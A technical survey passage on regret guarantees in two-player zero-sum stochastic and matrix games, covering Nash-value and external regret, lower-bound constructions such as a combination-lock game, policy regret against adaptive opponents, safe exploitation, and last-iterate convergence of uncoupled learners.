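Write $z^k$ for the learner's joint weights $w(v)\,\pi_h(a\mid s,v)$ in episode $k$, and $\langle z,g\rangle$ for the feedback added up with weights $z$. Let $z^\star$ put all weight on the correct table and play the equilibrium policy. Let $L^k$ be the expected loss of the policies played, divided by $H$, and $V^\star$ the equilibrium loss. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

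$$\frac{\mathrm{NR}(K)}{H}=\underbrace{\sum_k\langle z^k-z^\star,g^k\rangle}_{\text{mirror-descent regret}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\big(L^k-\langle z^k,g^k\rangle\big)}_{\text{drift error}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\Big(\langle z^\star,g^k\rangle-\frac{V^\star}{H}\Big)}_{\text{optimality gap}}.$$

The optimality gap is at most zero on average. At every state after the start, the equilibrium mixture keeps the expected loss at or below the correct table's entry whatever the opponent does, so the residual is at most zero. At the start, the ratio is 1 because the algorithm always sets $q=w$, and the table's entry is 0, so the residual is at most $V^\star/H$.

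The mirror-descent regret follows from a standard bound. With $N$ tables it is at most

$$\frac{S(\log N+\log A)}{\lambda}+\lambda\sum_k J^k,$$

where $J^k$ is the weighted sum of squared feedback in episode $k$ and $S$ now counts the states over all steps. The number of tables is at most $(HK+1)^S$, but only its logarithm enters, so the first term is of order $S^2/\lambda$. The difficulty lies in $J^k$ and the drift error, because the choice of local weights affects both.

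### Choosing the local weights

Drift arises when the guess a table passes to the next state differs from the guess the learner uses on arrival. Suppose the opponent in the two-step game picks 1 at the start, and two tables each have global weight 1/2. The first table has guess 0 for X and 1/2 for Y, and its mixture always picks 1, which leads to X. The second has guess 1/2 for X and 0 for Y, and its mixture always picks 2, which leads to Y. Both tables have residual 0 at the first step, because each table's mixture leads to the state where that table's guess is 0.

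If the learner also uses the global weights at the second step, the average guess there is 1/4 in either state. The residuals subtract this 1/4, although the first step never added it. The feedback therefore understates the normalised loss by 1/4, or half a unit of actual loss, in every episode. The drift disappears if the learner uses only the table with guess 0 for X when it is at X, and only the other table when it is at Y.

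Always trusting the table with the lowest guess would keep the drift at or below zero wherever the opponent sends play, but it can make the feedback very large. At a single state, $J$ is on average at most $\sum_v q(v)^2/w(v)$. This bound is 1 if the learner uses the global weights, 2 if it relies on one table of weight 1/2, and 1,000 if it relies on one table of weight 0.001.

The algorithm weighs the two costs against each other. In each episode it chooses

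$$q^k\in\arg\min_q\;\max_{P'}\;\big\{\mathrm{Drift}(q,P')+\lambda\,\bar J(q,P')\big\},$$

where $\bar J$ is the bound on $J$ added up along the episode. The maximum is over all possible transition probabilities $P'$, because hidden moves leave the learner unable to exclude any. The problem can be solved backwards from the last step, with the worst next state assumed after each action.

The central lemma is that this minimum is at most $2S\lambda$ whenever $\lambda\le1/(2S)$. The proof compares pools of tables. At a state $s$ of the last step, a pool $G$ with total global weight $m_G$ has a charge equal to its average guess for $s$ plus $2\lambda/m_G$. Let $U(s)$ be the lowest charge of any pool. Since no pool has a lower charge, multiplying by $m_G$ gives

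$$\sum_{v\in G}w(v)\,\big(U(s)-v(s)\big)\le2\lambda\qquad\text{for every }G.$$

Now let $G$ contain all tables whose guess is below $U(s)$. By the inequality, the average of the tables' guesses under the global weights is at most $2\lambda$ below the charge at $s$. The state can add this shortfall to the loss of the previous step. Repeating the argument backwards adds at most $2\lambda$ per state, and $2S\lambda$ in total, whichever states the opponent steers play to.

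Suppose $\lambda=0.01$ and two tables have guesses 0 and 1/2 for X. If their weights are equal, the charge is 0.04 for the low table alone and 0.27 for both together, so the learner should use only the low table. If the low table has a weight of only 0.01, the charge is 2 for the low table alone and 0.515 for both, so the learner should use both. The drift this causes is small because the low table rarely determines where play goes.

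### The bound and its size

The simplified analysis assumes the learner knows $Y_v(a)$ for every action. Adding the parts gives a normalised regret of order $S^2/\lambda+S\lambda K$, up to logarithms. This is smallest when $\lambda$ is of order $\sqrt{S/K}$, and multiplying by $H$ then gives a regret of $\tilde O(HS^{3/2}\sqrt K)$.

The full theorem differs in three ways. Since the learner sees the result of one action only, the cost per episode rises from $2S\lambda$ to $2S(A+1)\lambda$. An episode visits only $H$ states, which allows the update to penalise changes in the global weights less, and $S\log N$ falls to $H\log N$. Finally, the comparison table contains the empirical Nash values, rounded up to the grid, in place of the equilibrium values. Nobody can know this table until the last episode is over, but the proof covers all tables and all Markov policies at once, so it may pick the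 table afterwards. With high probability,

$$\mathrm{ENR}(K)\le\tilde O\left(H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}\right).$$

The opponent must commit to a Markov policy for each episode, but may choose it after seeing the learner's policy for that episode. The bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has.

To compare the new bound with V-OL's, we must count states the same way in both. With $\bar S$ states at each of $H$ steps, the new bound is $H^{5/2}\bar S\sqrt{AK}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller than V-OL's once $K$ exceeds $H^3\bar S^4A$, which is 100 million episodes for a game with ten steps, ten states per step and ten actions. With the theorem's explicit constants, the bound for the same game falls below the largest possible regret, $HK$, only after about 200 million episodes.

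The best known lower bound is $\Omega(H\sqrt{SAK})$, which holds even for a single decision-maker. The upper bound's dependence on $K$ and $A$ is therefore optimal up to logarithms, but the two bounds differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{HS}$, which is 32 in this example. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a sharper analysis or a stronger lower bound will close this gap.

They also report using OpenAI's GPT-6 to explore algorithmic ideas and develop proof arguments. They say it materially influenced the algorithm, its analysis and the lower bound for epoch V-learning, and that they verified all the proofs and take full responsibility for them.

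### The price in computation

The November algorithm stores every table in its list, together with a mixture of actions for each state. In the two-step game, there can be $K+1$ different guesses for each of X and Y, so 1,000 episodes require about a million tables. The paper bounds the total number of operations by roughly $S^2KN^{7/2}$, which is about $10^{25}$ even for this game. In the game with ten steps and ten states per step, the number of tables for a million episodes has about 600 digits.

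Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency, and their method has the same kind of problem. The tabular estimator has a bettor for every halfspace on a grid, and the number of functions $f$ on that grid is exponential in $S$. The policy that keeps the coefficient low also depends on an estimate that changes with the policy. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable policy exists, but the theorem gives no procedure for finding it.

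Both papers leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve $\sqrt K$ regret, each for its own benchmark. No later work appears to have found one. Among algorithms that can actually run against an arbitrary opponent whose moves are hidden, V-learning's $K^{2/3}$ is still the best proved worst-case rate.

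## Asking for more or less than the value of the game

The value of the game is a modest target against a weak opponent. If the opponent in the two-step game always picks 1, a learner can win every episode, but a learner that earns only 1/4 per episode still has no Nash-value regret. External regret counts the missed wins because it compares the learner with the best fixed policy against the opponent's actual play. Standard algorithms keep external regret low in matrix games, but no algorithm can do so in stochastic games in general unless the learner gets more information or the opponent is restricted.

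### Why matrix games are easier

In a matrix game played for $T$ rounds, some single action is always a best fixed policy in hindsight. The learner therefore only has to compare its $A$ actions. Each payoff is evidence about one of them, so a bandit algorithm keeps the external regret at order $\sqrt{AT}$ whatever the opponent does.

A stochastic game with $S$ states at each of $H$ steps has $A^{HS}$ deterministic Markov policies, which is $2^{100}$ for two actions, ten steps and ten states per step. Running a bandit algorithm with one arm per policy gives regret of order $H\sqrt{A^{HS}K}$. To do better, the learner must use each episode to judge many policies, including those that would have led to other states. This is possible when the payoffs change between episodes but the transition probabilities stay fixed, and Tian and colleagues cite algorithms for that problem whose regret grows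 as $\sqrt K$ and only polynomially with $S$, $A$ and $H$. But an opponent in a stochastic game also influences the transitions, so the learner may learn nothing about one path from what happens on another.

### The combination lock

Tian and colleagues prove a lower bound for the case where the opponent's moves are hidden, using a game modeled on a combination lock. The code is a string of bits $x_1,\dots,x_H$ that stays the same in every episode. Each step has two states, 0 and 1, and the learner picks 0 or 1. The right pick at step $h$ is $x_h$ in state 0 and the opposite bit in state 1. Before each episode, the opponent tosses a fair coin for every step to decide which of that step's two states is good. From a good state, the right pick leads to the next step's good state and the wrong pick to its bad one. A bad state leads only to bad states. The learner receives the higher payoff only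 if it is still in a good state at the end.

The learner cannot tell good states from bad ones. Whatever it picks, the next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the states it visits carry no information about the code. Only the final payoff does, and it improves only when all $H$ picks are right. The learner is therefore looking for one policy among $2^H$ and never finds out that a guess was nearly right. Yet the policy that follows the code is a fixed Markov policy that stays on the good path in every episode, so the learner's external regret grows with every miss. For any algorithm, the worst-case expected regret is at least of order

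$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^HK},\;K\right\}.$$

With 20 steps, $2^H$ is about a million, so the regret can grow in proportion to $K$ for roughly the first million episodes. The game is small, and the opponent needs only four moves, one for each way of assigning one of two next states to each of two picks.

This does not contradict the $\sqrt K$ bounds on Nash-value regret and empirical Nash-value regret for hidden moves. The opponent can always withhold the higher payoff, so the value of this game is the lower payoff, which a learner earns even if it never finds the code.

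If the opponent's four moves are exactly these four assignments, a learner who saw them could find the lock's code one bit at a time, in about $H$ episodes. From a good state the two picks lead to different states, and from a bad state they lead to the same state, so the learner can tell from the opponent's next move whether its last pick was right.

### Visible moves are not enough

Liu and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on adversarial opponents, constructed games in which seeing the moves does not help. They start from a partially observed decision problem, where a single player sees observations that depend on a hidden state. Their game reproduces each step of this problem in two steps:

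1. The learner is in a state that records the current observation $o$ and picks an action $a$. The game moves to a state that records both.
2. The opponent picks one of its moves, and that move is the next observation.

The opponent remembers the whole episode, so it can draw each observation with exactly the probability that the hidden state would have given it. The learner sees the opponent's move, but this adds no information because the move is the next state. A problem with $O$ observations and $A$ actions becomes a game twice as long, with $OA+O$ states.

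Some partially observed problems take exponentially many episodes to learn. From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that the regret against the best fixed Markov policy can be of order $\min\{K,2^H\}$ in a game with a constant number of states and actions, even if the opponent plays the same history-dependent policy in every episode.

Restricting the opponent to Markov policies does not solve the problem either. In a latent decision process, each episode uses one of several sets of transition probabilities, chosen at random and hidden from the player. An opponent can imitate this by drawing one of $H$ Markov policies at random before each episode. The learner sees the opponent's moves but not which policy produced them, and its regret can be of order $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$. If the opponent instead plays a single fixed Markov policy, the learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt K$.

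These theorems conflict with a claim in the November 2026 paper on hidden moves by Liu and colleagues (a different group), whose introduction calls sublinear external regret "well established" when moves are visible. The learner can get a bound with a factor exponential in $H$ by treating every policy as a bandit arm, but this also works when moves are hidden, so it cannot be the difference the introduction describes. Earlier papers on visible moves, such as those by Wei and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, bound Nash-value regret, and the claim would be correct for that measure.

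### When the opponent reveals its policy

Regret of order $\sqrt K$ without the exponential factor becomes possible if the opponent discloses its full policy after each episode. Liu and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm for this setting, OP-EXP3, which keeps a weight for every policy in the baseline class, the set of policies that the learner wants to match. Each episode has three parts:

1. The learner draws a policy according to the weights and plays it.
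2. The opponent reveals the policy it has just used. For every baseline policy, the learner calculates an optimistic estimate of what that policy would have earned against it, using transition probabilities estimated from all earlier episodes.
3. The learner multiplies up the weights of the policies with high estimates.

Seeing the opponent's moves is not enough for the second part. Once the learner knows the opponent's policy, it can use one episode to estimate the value of every alternative policy, including those that would have led to other states. The regret grows with the logarithm of the number of baseline policies, which is $HS\log A$ for the class of all deterministic Markov policies. For this class, the regret bound is $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^4S^2AK})$, where $A$ counts pairs of actions ($AB$ in the usual notation) and $S$ counts states per step. The opponent may use any general policies.

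Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound falls below the largest possible regret after a million episodes in a game with ten steps, ten states per step and ten actions per player. Computation is a bigger obstacle because the algorithm must update $10^{100}$ weights after every episode.

A learner who wants to match the best general policy has far more policies to compare. Liu and colleagues handle this case when the opponent draws its policies from a finite set, which the learner need not know in advance. The best general policy in hindsight is a best response to some mixture of the policies the opponent has used. The learner therefore keeps weights only for best responses to a fine grid of such mixtures, and recomputes them whenever the opponent uses a new policy. If the opponent uses $M$ different policies, the extra regret is at most of order $\sqrt{MSABH^3K}+MH\sqrt K$, so it grows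 more slowly than $K$ as long as $M$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$.

When the baseline contains all general policies and the opponent has exponentially many, the regret is again of order $\min\{K,2^H\}$ in the worst case. The proof uses a game with one state, two actions per player and a payoff of 1 if the final picks match. The opponent draws a new random sequence of picks for each episode. With 40 steps and 10,000 episodes, almost certainly no two sequences share the same first 39 picks. A policy chosen in hindsight can therefore use those 39 picks to identify the episode and match the final pick every time, while the learner wins half the time and has a regret of about 5,000. This regret is weak evidence against the learner, because the benchmark policy is fitted to random picks and would win only half of any later episodes.

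### Computation remains hard

An efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist even when the opponent reveals its policies. Liu and colleagues consider a learner that knows the transition probabilities and competes only with Markov policies. Its opponent draws at random from a small known set of Markov policies and reveals each one. They prove that, even in this very favourable case, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of the form $\mathrm{poly}(S,A,H)\cdot K^{1-c}$ with $c>0$, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

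The proof builds on a reduction from 3-SAT, which asks for truth values that make every clause in a list true, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. In a small game that shows the connection, the learner picks a truth value for variable $h$ at step $h$, and each opponent policy represents one clause. The opponent's moves specify which variables occur in the clause and whether they are negated. The learner gets a payoff of 1 if its picks make the clause true, and the state records only whether they have done so yet. A Markov policy therefore assigns the same value to a variable whichever clause the opponent drew, as long as the clause is not yet true. It gets a payoff of 1 against every clause exactly when its values solve the 3-SAT problem, so finding the best Markov policy is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

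### Opponents who react

External regret can be misleading when the opponent reacts to the learner. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies always plays a best response to the learner's current policy. If the learner always picks 1, the opponent always picks 2, and the learner earns nothing. The learner's external regret is 1 per round, because always picking 2 would have matched all the opponent's moves. But the opponent would have responded to that policy by picking 1, and the learner would still have earned nothing. The best policy against this opponent is the even mixture, which earns 1/2.

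*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, by Nguyen-Tang and Arora, measures this loss by policy regret. Let $f_k(\mu^1,\dots,\mu^k)$ be the opponent's policy in episode $k$ after the learner has chosen $\mu^1,\dots,\mu^k$. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}(K)=\max_{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\mu,f_k(\mu,\dots,\mu)}-V^{\mu^k,f_k(\mu^1,\dots,\mu^k)}\right).$$

In the example it is 1/2 per round. For an opponent who always plays a best response, policy regret equals Nash-value regret, so the algorithms that keep Nash-value regret low also keep policy regret low.

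For other opponents Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove three lower bounds:

- An opponent with unlimited memory can force policy regret proportional to $K$. It can base all its later play on the learner's policy in the first episode, which the learner cannot take back.
- An opponent who ignores the learner but changes policy between episodes makes policy regret equal to external regret. The latent-process construction then gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{K(SA/L)^L}$ when the opponent uses $L$ policies. If $S=L=H$, this is $\sqrt{A^HK}$.
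- An opponent whose policy is a fixed function of the learner's current policy can force regret of order $\min\{K,|\Pi|\}$, where $\Pi$ is the learner's set of policies. The opponent may react completely differently to two policies that differ at a single state, so the learner has to try them all.

Revealed policies do not help in the last case, because they show only how the opponent reacted to policies the learner has already played.

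The positive results assume a consistent opponent, whose action probabilities in a state depend only on how the learner plays in that same state and step. With a consistent opponent, a learner that uses deterministic policies has only $HSA$ reactions to learn. Nguyen-Tang and Arora estimate these reactions from the observed moves by maximum likelihood and combine them with optimistic value estimates. They obtain policy regret of $\tilde O(H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2BK})$ against an opponent who reacts only to the learner's current policy.

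If the opponent reacts to the learner's last $m$ policies, its reaction takes $m-1$ episodes to settle after each change of policy. The learner therefore plays each exploratory policy in long blocks and gradually discards bad policies. Its regret still grows as $\sqrt K$, but the bound contains a factor $1/\sqrt{d^\star}$, where $d^\star$ is the smallest positive probability with which a policy reaches any state and action. It is not known whether this factor is necessary. Both algorithms search an exponentially large set of policies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies the same kind of opponent with bounded memory when the players do not see the full state.

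Consistency excludes many opponents who play well, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider it natural for a self-interested opponent. Suppose the opponent first chooses between two rooms and then plays matching pennies in the chosen room. If the learner mixes evenly in the left room and always picks 1 in the right room, the opponent should go right. If the learner swaps its policies for the two rooms, the opponent should go left. The learner's policy at the first step is the same in both cases, so a consistent opponent would have to choose the same room both times.

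### What one can win from an opponent who learns

If the opponent itself has low external regret, there is little to win beyond the value. Consider a matrix game $G$ with value $v$, and let the opponent's external regret over $T$ rounds be at most $R$. If the learner plays mixtures $x_t$ with average $\bar x$, and the opponent plays $y_t$, then

$$\sum_tx_t^{\top}Gy_t\;\le\;\min_y\sum_tx_t^{\top}Gy+R\;=\;T\min_y\bar x^{\top}Gy+R\;\le\;Tv+R.$$

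An equilibrium mixture already secures $Tv$, so at most $R$ is left to win, which is typically of order $\sqrt T$.

In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) ask how much of this surplus a player can collect if it knows the game and the opponent's learning rule. The opponent uses Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a family of algorithms that favour actions with good past results but penalise extreme mixtures. The learning rate $\eta$ determines how strongly the opponent reacts to past results.

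One source of surplus is the opponent's initial ignorance. While the player repeats its equilibrium mixture, the opponent tries actions that are not best responses to it, which gives the player a surplus of order $N/\eta$, where $N$ is the number of such actions. In rock-paper-scissors, every action is a best response to the equilibrium mixture, so this surplus is zero.

The other source of earnings above the value is the opponent's delay in reacting. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies uses exponential weights. It starts with an even mixture, and the player picks 1. The opponent then plays 2 with probability about $1/2+\eta/4$, and the player picks 2 to match it. After these two rounds, both of the opponent's actions have done equally well, so the cycle can repeat. The player earns about $\eta/4$ more than the value in every two rounds, or $\eta T/8$ in total. With $\eta=0.001$ and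 a million rounds, that is 125 wins on top of the expected 500,000.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that a similar alternating strategy earns a surplus of order $\eta T$ in most games with random payoffs. The constant in their bound is below one millionth for a 3 × 3 game against exponential weights. The opponent best limits the two kinds of surplus by choosing $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, which keeps each at most of order $\sqrt T$.

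Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, showed that a player who knows the opponent's current mixture can come within $R$ of the best possible plan without planning ahead, by playing the best single action against that mixture in every round. This earns at least $v$ per round, and no plan can earn more than $Tv+R$ in total. But the surplus over $Tv$ is at most $R$, so this strategy may earn none of it. The paper therefore also constructs sequences of single actions that keep a surplus of order $N/\eta$ or $\eta T$, up to rounding losses, in games where mixtures can earn one. When the game is not zero-sum, no polynomial-time method can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan, unless P = NP.

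The upper limit of $Tv+R$ also holds in stochastic games if the opponent has low external regret against all general policies. The lower bounds above show that no opponent can guarantee such low regret in every game, so the learner may be able to win more in stochastic games.

### Exploiting an opponent at bounded risk

A learner who plays an equilibrium policy is safe but may win nothing from a weak opponent. A bandit algorithm will exploit the opponent but can first lose an amount of order $\sqrt T$. According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), McCracken and Bowling bounded such losses in 2004 for strategies that model the opponent, and Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed strategies in 2015 that exploit the opponent within an explicit safety allowance. Those strategies had no guarantee on how much they win.

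Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, provide both guarantees for repeated matrix games in which the learner sees only its own payoffs. The learner starts with a safe mixture that gives every action a probability of at least $\delta$. If payoffs span a range of 1, its expected regret is

$$\text{at most }1\text{ against the safe mixture, and }\;\tilde O\big(\sqrt T/\delta\big)\;\text{ against the best fixed mixture.}$$

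In a symmetric game, where both players have the same options and the value is 0, the learner can use an equilibrium as its safe mixture. The learner then loses at most 1 in expectation over the whole match, however long the match lasts. If a fixed mixture could win an amount proportional to $T$, the learner also wins an amount proportional to $T$, provided the opponent's play does not depend on the learner's past moves.

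The learner plays a bandit algorithm's mixture with weight $\alpha$ and the safe mixture with weight $1-\alpha$. It starts with $\alpha=1/R$, where $R=\sqrt{2T\log A}/\delta$ bounds the bandit algorithm's regret. When the estimated payoffs show that the safe mixture has fallen more than $2R$ behind the best fixed mixture, the learner doubles $\alpha$ and restarts the bandit algorithm.

The losses stay bounded because gains from earlier phases offset the possible loss in the current one. In phase $k$ the weight on the bandit algorithm is $\alpha = 2^{k-1}/R$, so the learner can lose at most about $2^{k-1}$ relative to the safe mixture. When a phase ends, the best fixed mixture is $2R$ ahead of the safe one and the bandit algorithm is at most $R$ behind the best. The bandit algorithm has therefore gained at least $R$ on the safe mixture, and the learner has gained at least $\alpha R = 2^{k-1}$.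 The gains from the phases before phase $k$ add up to at least $2^{k-1}-1$, so the net loss is at most about 1.

The minimum probability $\delta$ matters because a safe mixture that plays every action gathers information about all of them without additional loss. If the safe strategy is a single action, no algorithm can have both constant regret against it and sublinear regret against all the other actions. Müller and colleagues also prove that regret against the best mixture must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T/\delta}$. If the equilibrium never uses some actions, the learner can leave them out and keep the safety guarantee, but it then competes only with mixtures of the remaining actions.

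With the parameters from the proof, the learner is slow to exploit its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the safe mixture earns 1/2 less per round than always playing paper. In a match of 10,000 rounds, $R$ is about 445 and each phase takes about 1,800 rounds, so $\alpha$ is only about 7% at the end. In a match of a million rounds, the learner stops using the safe mixture entirely after about 230,000 rounds.

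Müller and colleagues extend the result to games with several steps and hidden information, as long as every situation can be reached in only one way and players never forget what they have seen. The bound becomes $\tilde O(\sqrt{XH^3T}/\delta)$, where $X$ is the number of situations the learner can distinguish. A stochastic game fits this form if each history counts as a separate situation, but $X$ then grows exponentially with $H$, so the result does not avoid the lower bounds for stochastic games.

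They tested the algorithm on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, in matches of 1,000 rounds, each repeated five times. It lost nothing to the equilibrium strategy or to an ordinary bandit algorithm. Against two opponents with systematic mistakes, it first earned about as much as the equilibrium strategy, then began to exploit them nearly as well as possible. It did so much sooner than the proof's parameters would suggest for rock-paper-scissors.

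### A lower target and logarithmic regret

Even in matrix games, no algorithm can guarantee that external regret grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, use a lower benchmark to get faster rates. They compare the learner with the pure-strategy maximin value,

$$v^{\mathrm{pure}}=\max_a\min_b\,G(a,b),$$

the most that a player can guarantee without randomising. In a matrix game, it is the same benchmark that Appel and Kosoy use for an opponent who sees the learner's action before replying.

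Every learner meets this benchmark in matching pennies. But when some pair of single actions $(a^\star,b^\star)$ is a Nash equilibrium, the benchmark equals the value of the game, and regret against it is the same as Nash-value regret.

With hidden moves, Ito and colleagues analyse Tsallis-INF, an existing bandit algorithm whose external regret is at most $8\sqrt{AT}+2$ when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If no pair of single actions is an equilibrium, the value exceeds $v^{\mathrm{pure}}$ by some $\Delta>0$, and the regret against $v^{\mathrm{pure}}$ is at most

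$$8\sqrt{AT}+2-\Delta T\;\le\;\frac{16A}{\Delta}+2,$$

however long the game lasts. For rock-paper-scissors, where $\Delta=1$, the limit is 50. Any algorithm with external regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ has a bound of this kind.

If a pair $(a^\star,b^\star)$ is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player loses by deviating alone, the regret grows only as $\log T$. Let $\Delta^{\mathrm r}$ be the smallest loss the learner can suffer by deviating and $\Delta^{\mathrm c}$ the smallest loss for the opponent. As long as the opponent plays $b^\star$, the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem with fixed average payoffs, which costs about $\log T/\Delta^{\mathrm r}$ for each inferior action. The opponent can confuse the learner by deviating, but each deviation gives the learner's equilibrium action at least $\Delta^{\mathrm c}$ more than the benchmark. If the opponent deviates $C$ times, the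 added regret is at most of order $\sqrt{CA\log T/\Delta^{\mathrm r}}-C\Delta^{\mathrm c}$. The second term eventually outweighs the first, so whatever $C$ is, the total stays at order

$$\frac{A\log T}{\Delta^{\mathrm r}\Delta^{\mathrm c}}.$$

The product in the denominator is unavoidable against an arbitrary opponent, because Ito and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\min\{1/(\Delta^{\mathrm r}\Delta^{\mathrm c}),\sqrt T\}$. In self-play, the same algorithm has regret of order $(1/\Delta^{\mathrm r}+1/\Delta^{\mathrm c})\log T$ when each player has two actions. If both gaps are 0.01, then for large $T$ and ignoring logarithms, the bounds are of order 10,000 against an arbitrary opponent and 200 in self-play.

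The remaining case is a non-strict equilibrium in single actions, where regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable with hidden moves. Suppose the learner gets 0 on average except when both players choose their second action, which gives −1. An opponent who chooses its second action with probability $1/\sqrt T$ makes the learner's second action worse by only $1/\sqrt T$ per round. If individual payoffs are noisy, $T$ rounds are too few to detect this difference reliably, and the losses add up to order $\sqrt T$.

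With visible moves, Ito and colleagues use an algorithm called Maximin-UCB. It keeps an optimistic estimate for each pair of actions and plays the single action with the best worst case under these estimates. If the opponent's reply leads to a pair that pays $\Delta_{ab}$ less than $v^{\mathrm{pure}}$, the estimate for that pair must have been too high by at least $\Delta_{ab}$. This can happen only about $\log T/\Delta_{ab}^2$ times before the data correct the estimate. The regret is therefore of order

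$$\sum_{a,b:\,\Delta_{ab}>0}\left(\Delta_{ab}+\frac{\log T}{\Delta_{ab}}\right),$$

and this holds whether or not the game has an equilibrium in single actions.

Seeing the moves does not always give the better bound. Take a small $\varepsilon>0$ and the two games

$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&-\varepsilon\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&\varepsilon\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both games have a strict equilibrium in the top left corner, with value 0. In $G_1$ either player loses 1 by deviating from equilibrium, so Tsallis-INF has regret of order $\log T$, while the bound for Maximin-UCB is $\log T/\varepsilon$ because one pair of actions has a payoff only $\varepsilon$ below the value. In $G_2$ the opponent loses only $\varepsilon$ by deviating, which raises the bound for Tsallis-INF to $\log T/\varepsilon$. The only pair below the value has payoff −1, so Maximin-UCB has regret of order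 $\log T$. It is not known whether one algorithm can achieve the better of the two bounds in every game.

Ito and colleagues extend both methods to one-shot games with very many actions, where each action is a vector of features and the payoff is $x^{\top}Gy$ for an unknown matrix $G$. With $d$ features per player and visible moves, the regret is of order $d^4\log^2T/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest positive shortfall of any pair, and does not depend on the number of actions. With hidden moves and a strict equilibrium, the part of the bound that grows with $T$ is $d\log A\log T/(\Delta^{\mathrm r}\Delta^{\mathrm c})$, and a further term of order $A\log A$ does not grow with $T$. With a million actions, this second term is about 14 million, ignoring constant factors, so the bound is useful only in very long games.

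## Two separate learners whose play must settle

Two players can also learn by each running their own copy of a prescribed algorithm, so neither has to plan for a worst-case opponent. Cai, Luo, Wei and Zheng, in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, call such learning uncoupled if each copy receives only the current state and its own payoffs, and the copies exchange no messages and share no random numbers. Nash V-learning nearly meets this definition, but its guarantee covers a policy assembled from past play. Last-iterate convergence is a stronger guarantee because it requires the policies in use to approach equilibrium.

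One practical reason to want play to settle is that averaging past policies is easy when each policy is a table of probabilities, but it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025, *The Harder Path*).

### Convergence, rationality and regret

Work on such learners long predates finite bounds. In 2001, Bowling and Veloso set out two requirements for a learning algorithm. An algorithm is convergent if the players' policies approach equilibrium when both use it. It is rational if, whenever the opponent's policy approaches a fixed policy, the learner's policy approaches a best response to it.

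An uncoupled learner that converges to equilibrium must also find a best response to a fixed opponent. Suppose the opponent always plays each action with equal probability. Now consider a second game in which the opponent's choice has no effect, and every payoff and transition probability equals its average over those equally likely actions. A learner that sees only states and its own payoffs cannot tell the two games apart. In the second game an equilibrium policy is an optimal policy, so a learner that converges to equilibrium finds one, and that policy is a best response in the first game.

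To keep external regret low against an opponent who never settles, a learner has to keep reacting to what the opponent has just done. This conflicts with the need for play to settle, because if both players react this way, each one's adjustment gives the other a reason to adjust. A learner who reacts weakly settles more easily but exploits a changing opponent more slowly. Muthukumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that certain algorithms with the best possible regret rate, $\sqrt T$, do not converge when they play each other.

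### Why ordinary updates cycle

In matching pennies, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the learner and the opponent pick 1. Both use exponential weights with learning rate $\eta$, and for now each sees the average payoff of both its actions. In terms of the log-odds $u=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $w=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, one round is

$$u\leftarrow u+\eta(2q-1),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta(2p-1).$$

The learner moves towards the opponent's more likely pick, and the opponent moves away from the learner's. This does not bring them to equilibrium. The function $f=-\ln[\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\,]$ is smallest at equilibrium and convex in $(u,w)$, with gradient $(2p-1,\,2q-1)$. The step $\eta(2q-1,\,-(2p-1))$ is perpendicular to this gradient, and a convex function never falls along such a step. The players therefore circle the equilibrium and drift slowly outwards.

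When play starts at $p=0.6$ and $q=0.5$ with $\eta=0.01$, one circuit takes about 1,260 rounds, and each circuit is about 1.6% wider than the last. The duality gap starts at 0.1 and never falls below that.

The averages still converge, as the conversion from regret to average policies guarantees. Adding up the first update over $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t q_t-\frac12=\frac{u_T-u_0}{2\eta T},$$

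and after a full circuit $u$ is almost back where it began. According to Cai and colleagues, cycling is unavoidable for the whole Follow-the-Regularized-Leader family.

### Pulling the policies inward

Regularisation adds a small reward for randomness to each player's payoff. With an entropy reward of strength $\varepsilon$, the updates become

$$u\leftarrow(1-\eta\varepsilon)\,u+\eta(2q-1),\qquad w\leftarrow(1-\eta\varepsilon)\,w-\eta(2p-1).$$

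Each round now shrinks the log-odds slightly, so play spirals inward instead of circling, as long as the shrinking outweighs the outward drift. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the distance from equilibrium falls to about 1% of its initial size in 10,000 rounds.

The pull leads to the equilibrium in matching pennies, where the equilibrium is the even mixture, but not in most games. If one action is better than another by 0.1 whatever the opponent does, a player with $\varepsilon=0.05$ settles on choosing the worse one 12% of the time. So $\varepsilon$ has to decrease, but slowly enough that the policies can follow the equilibrium of the regularised game as it moves.

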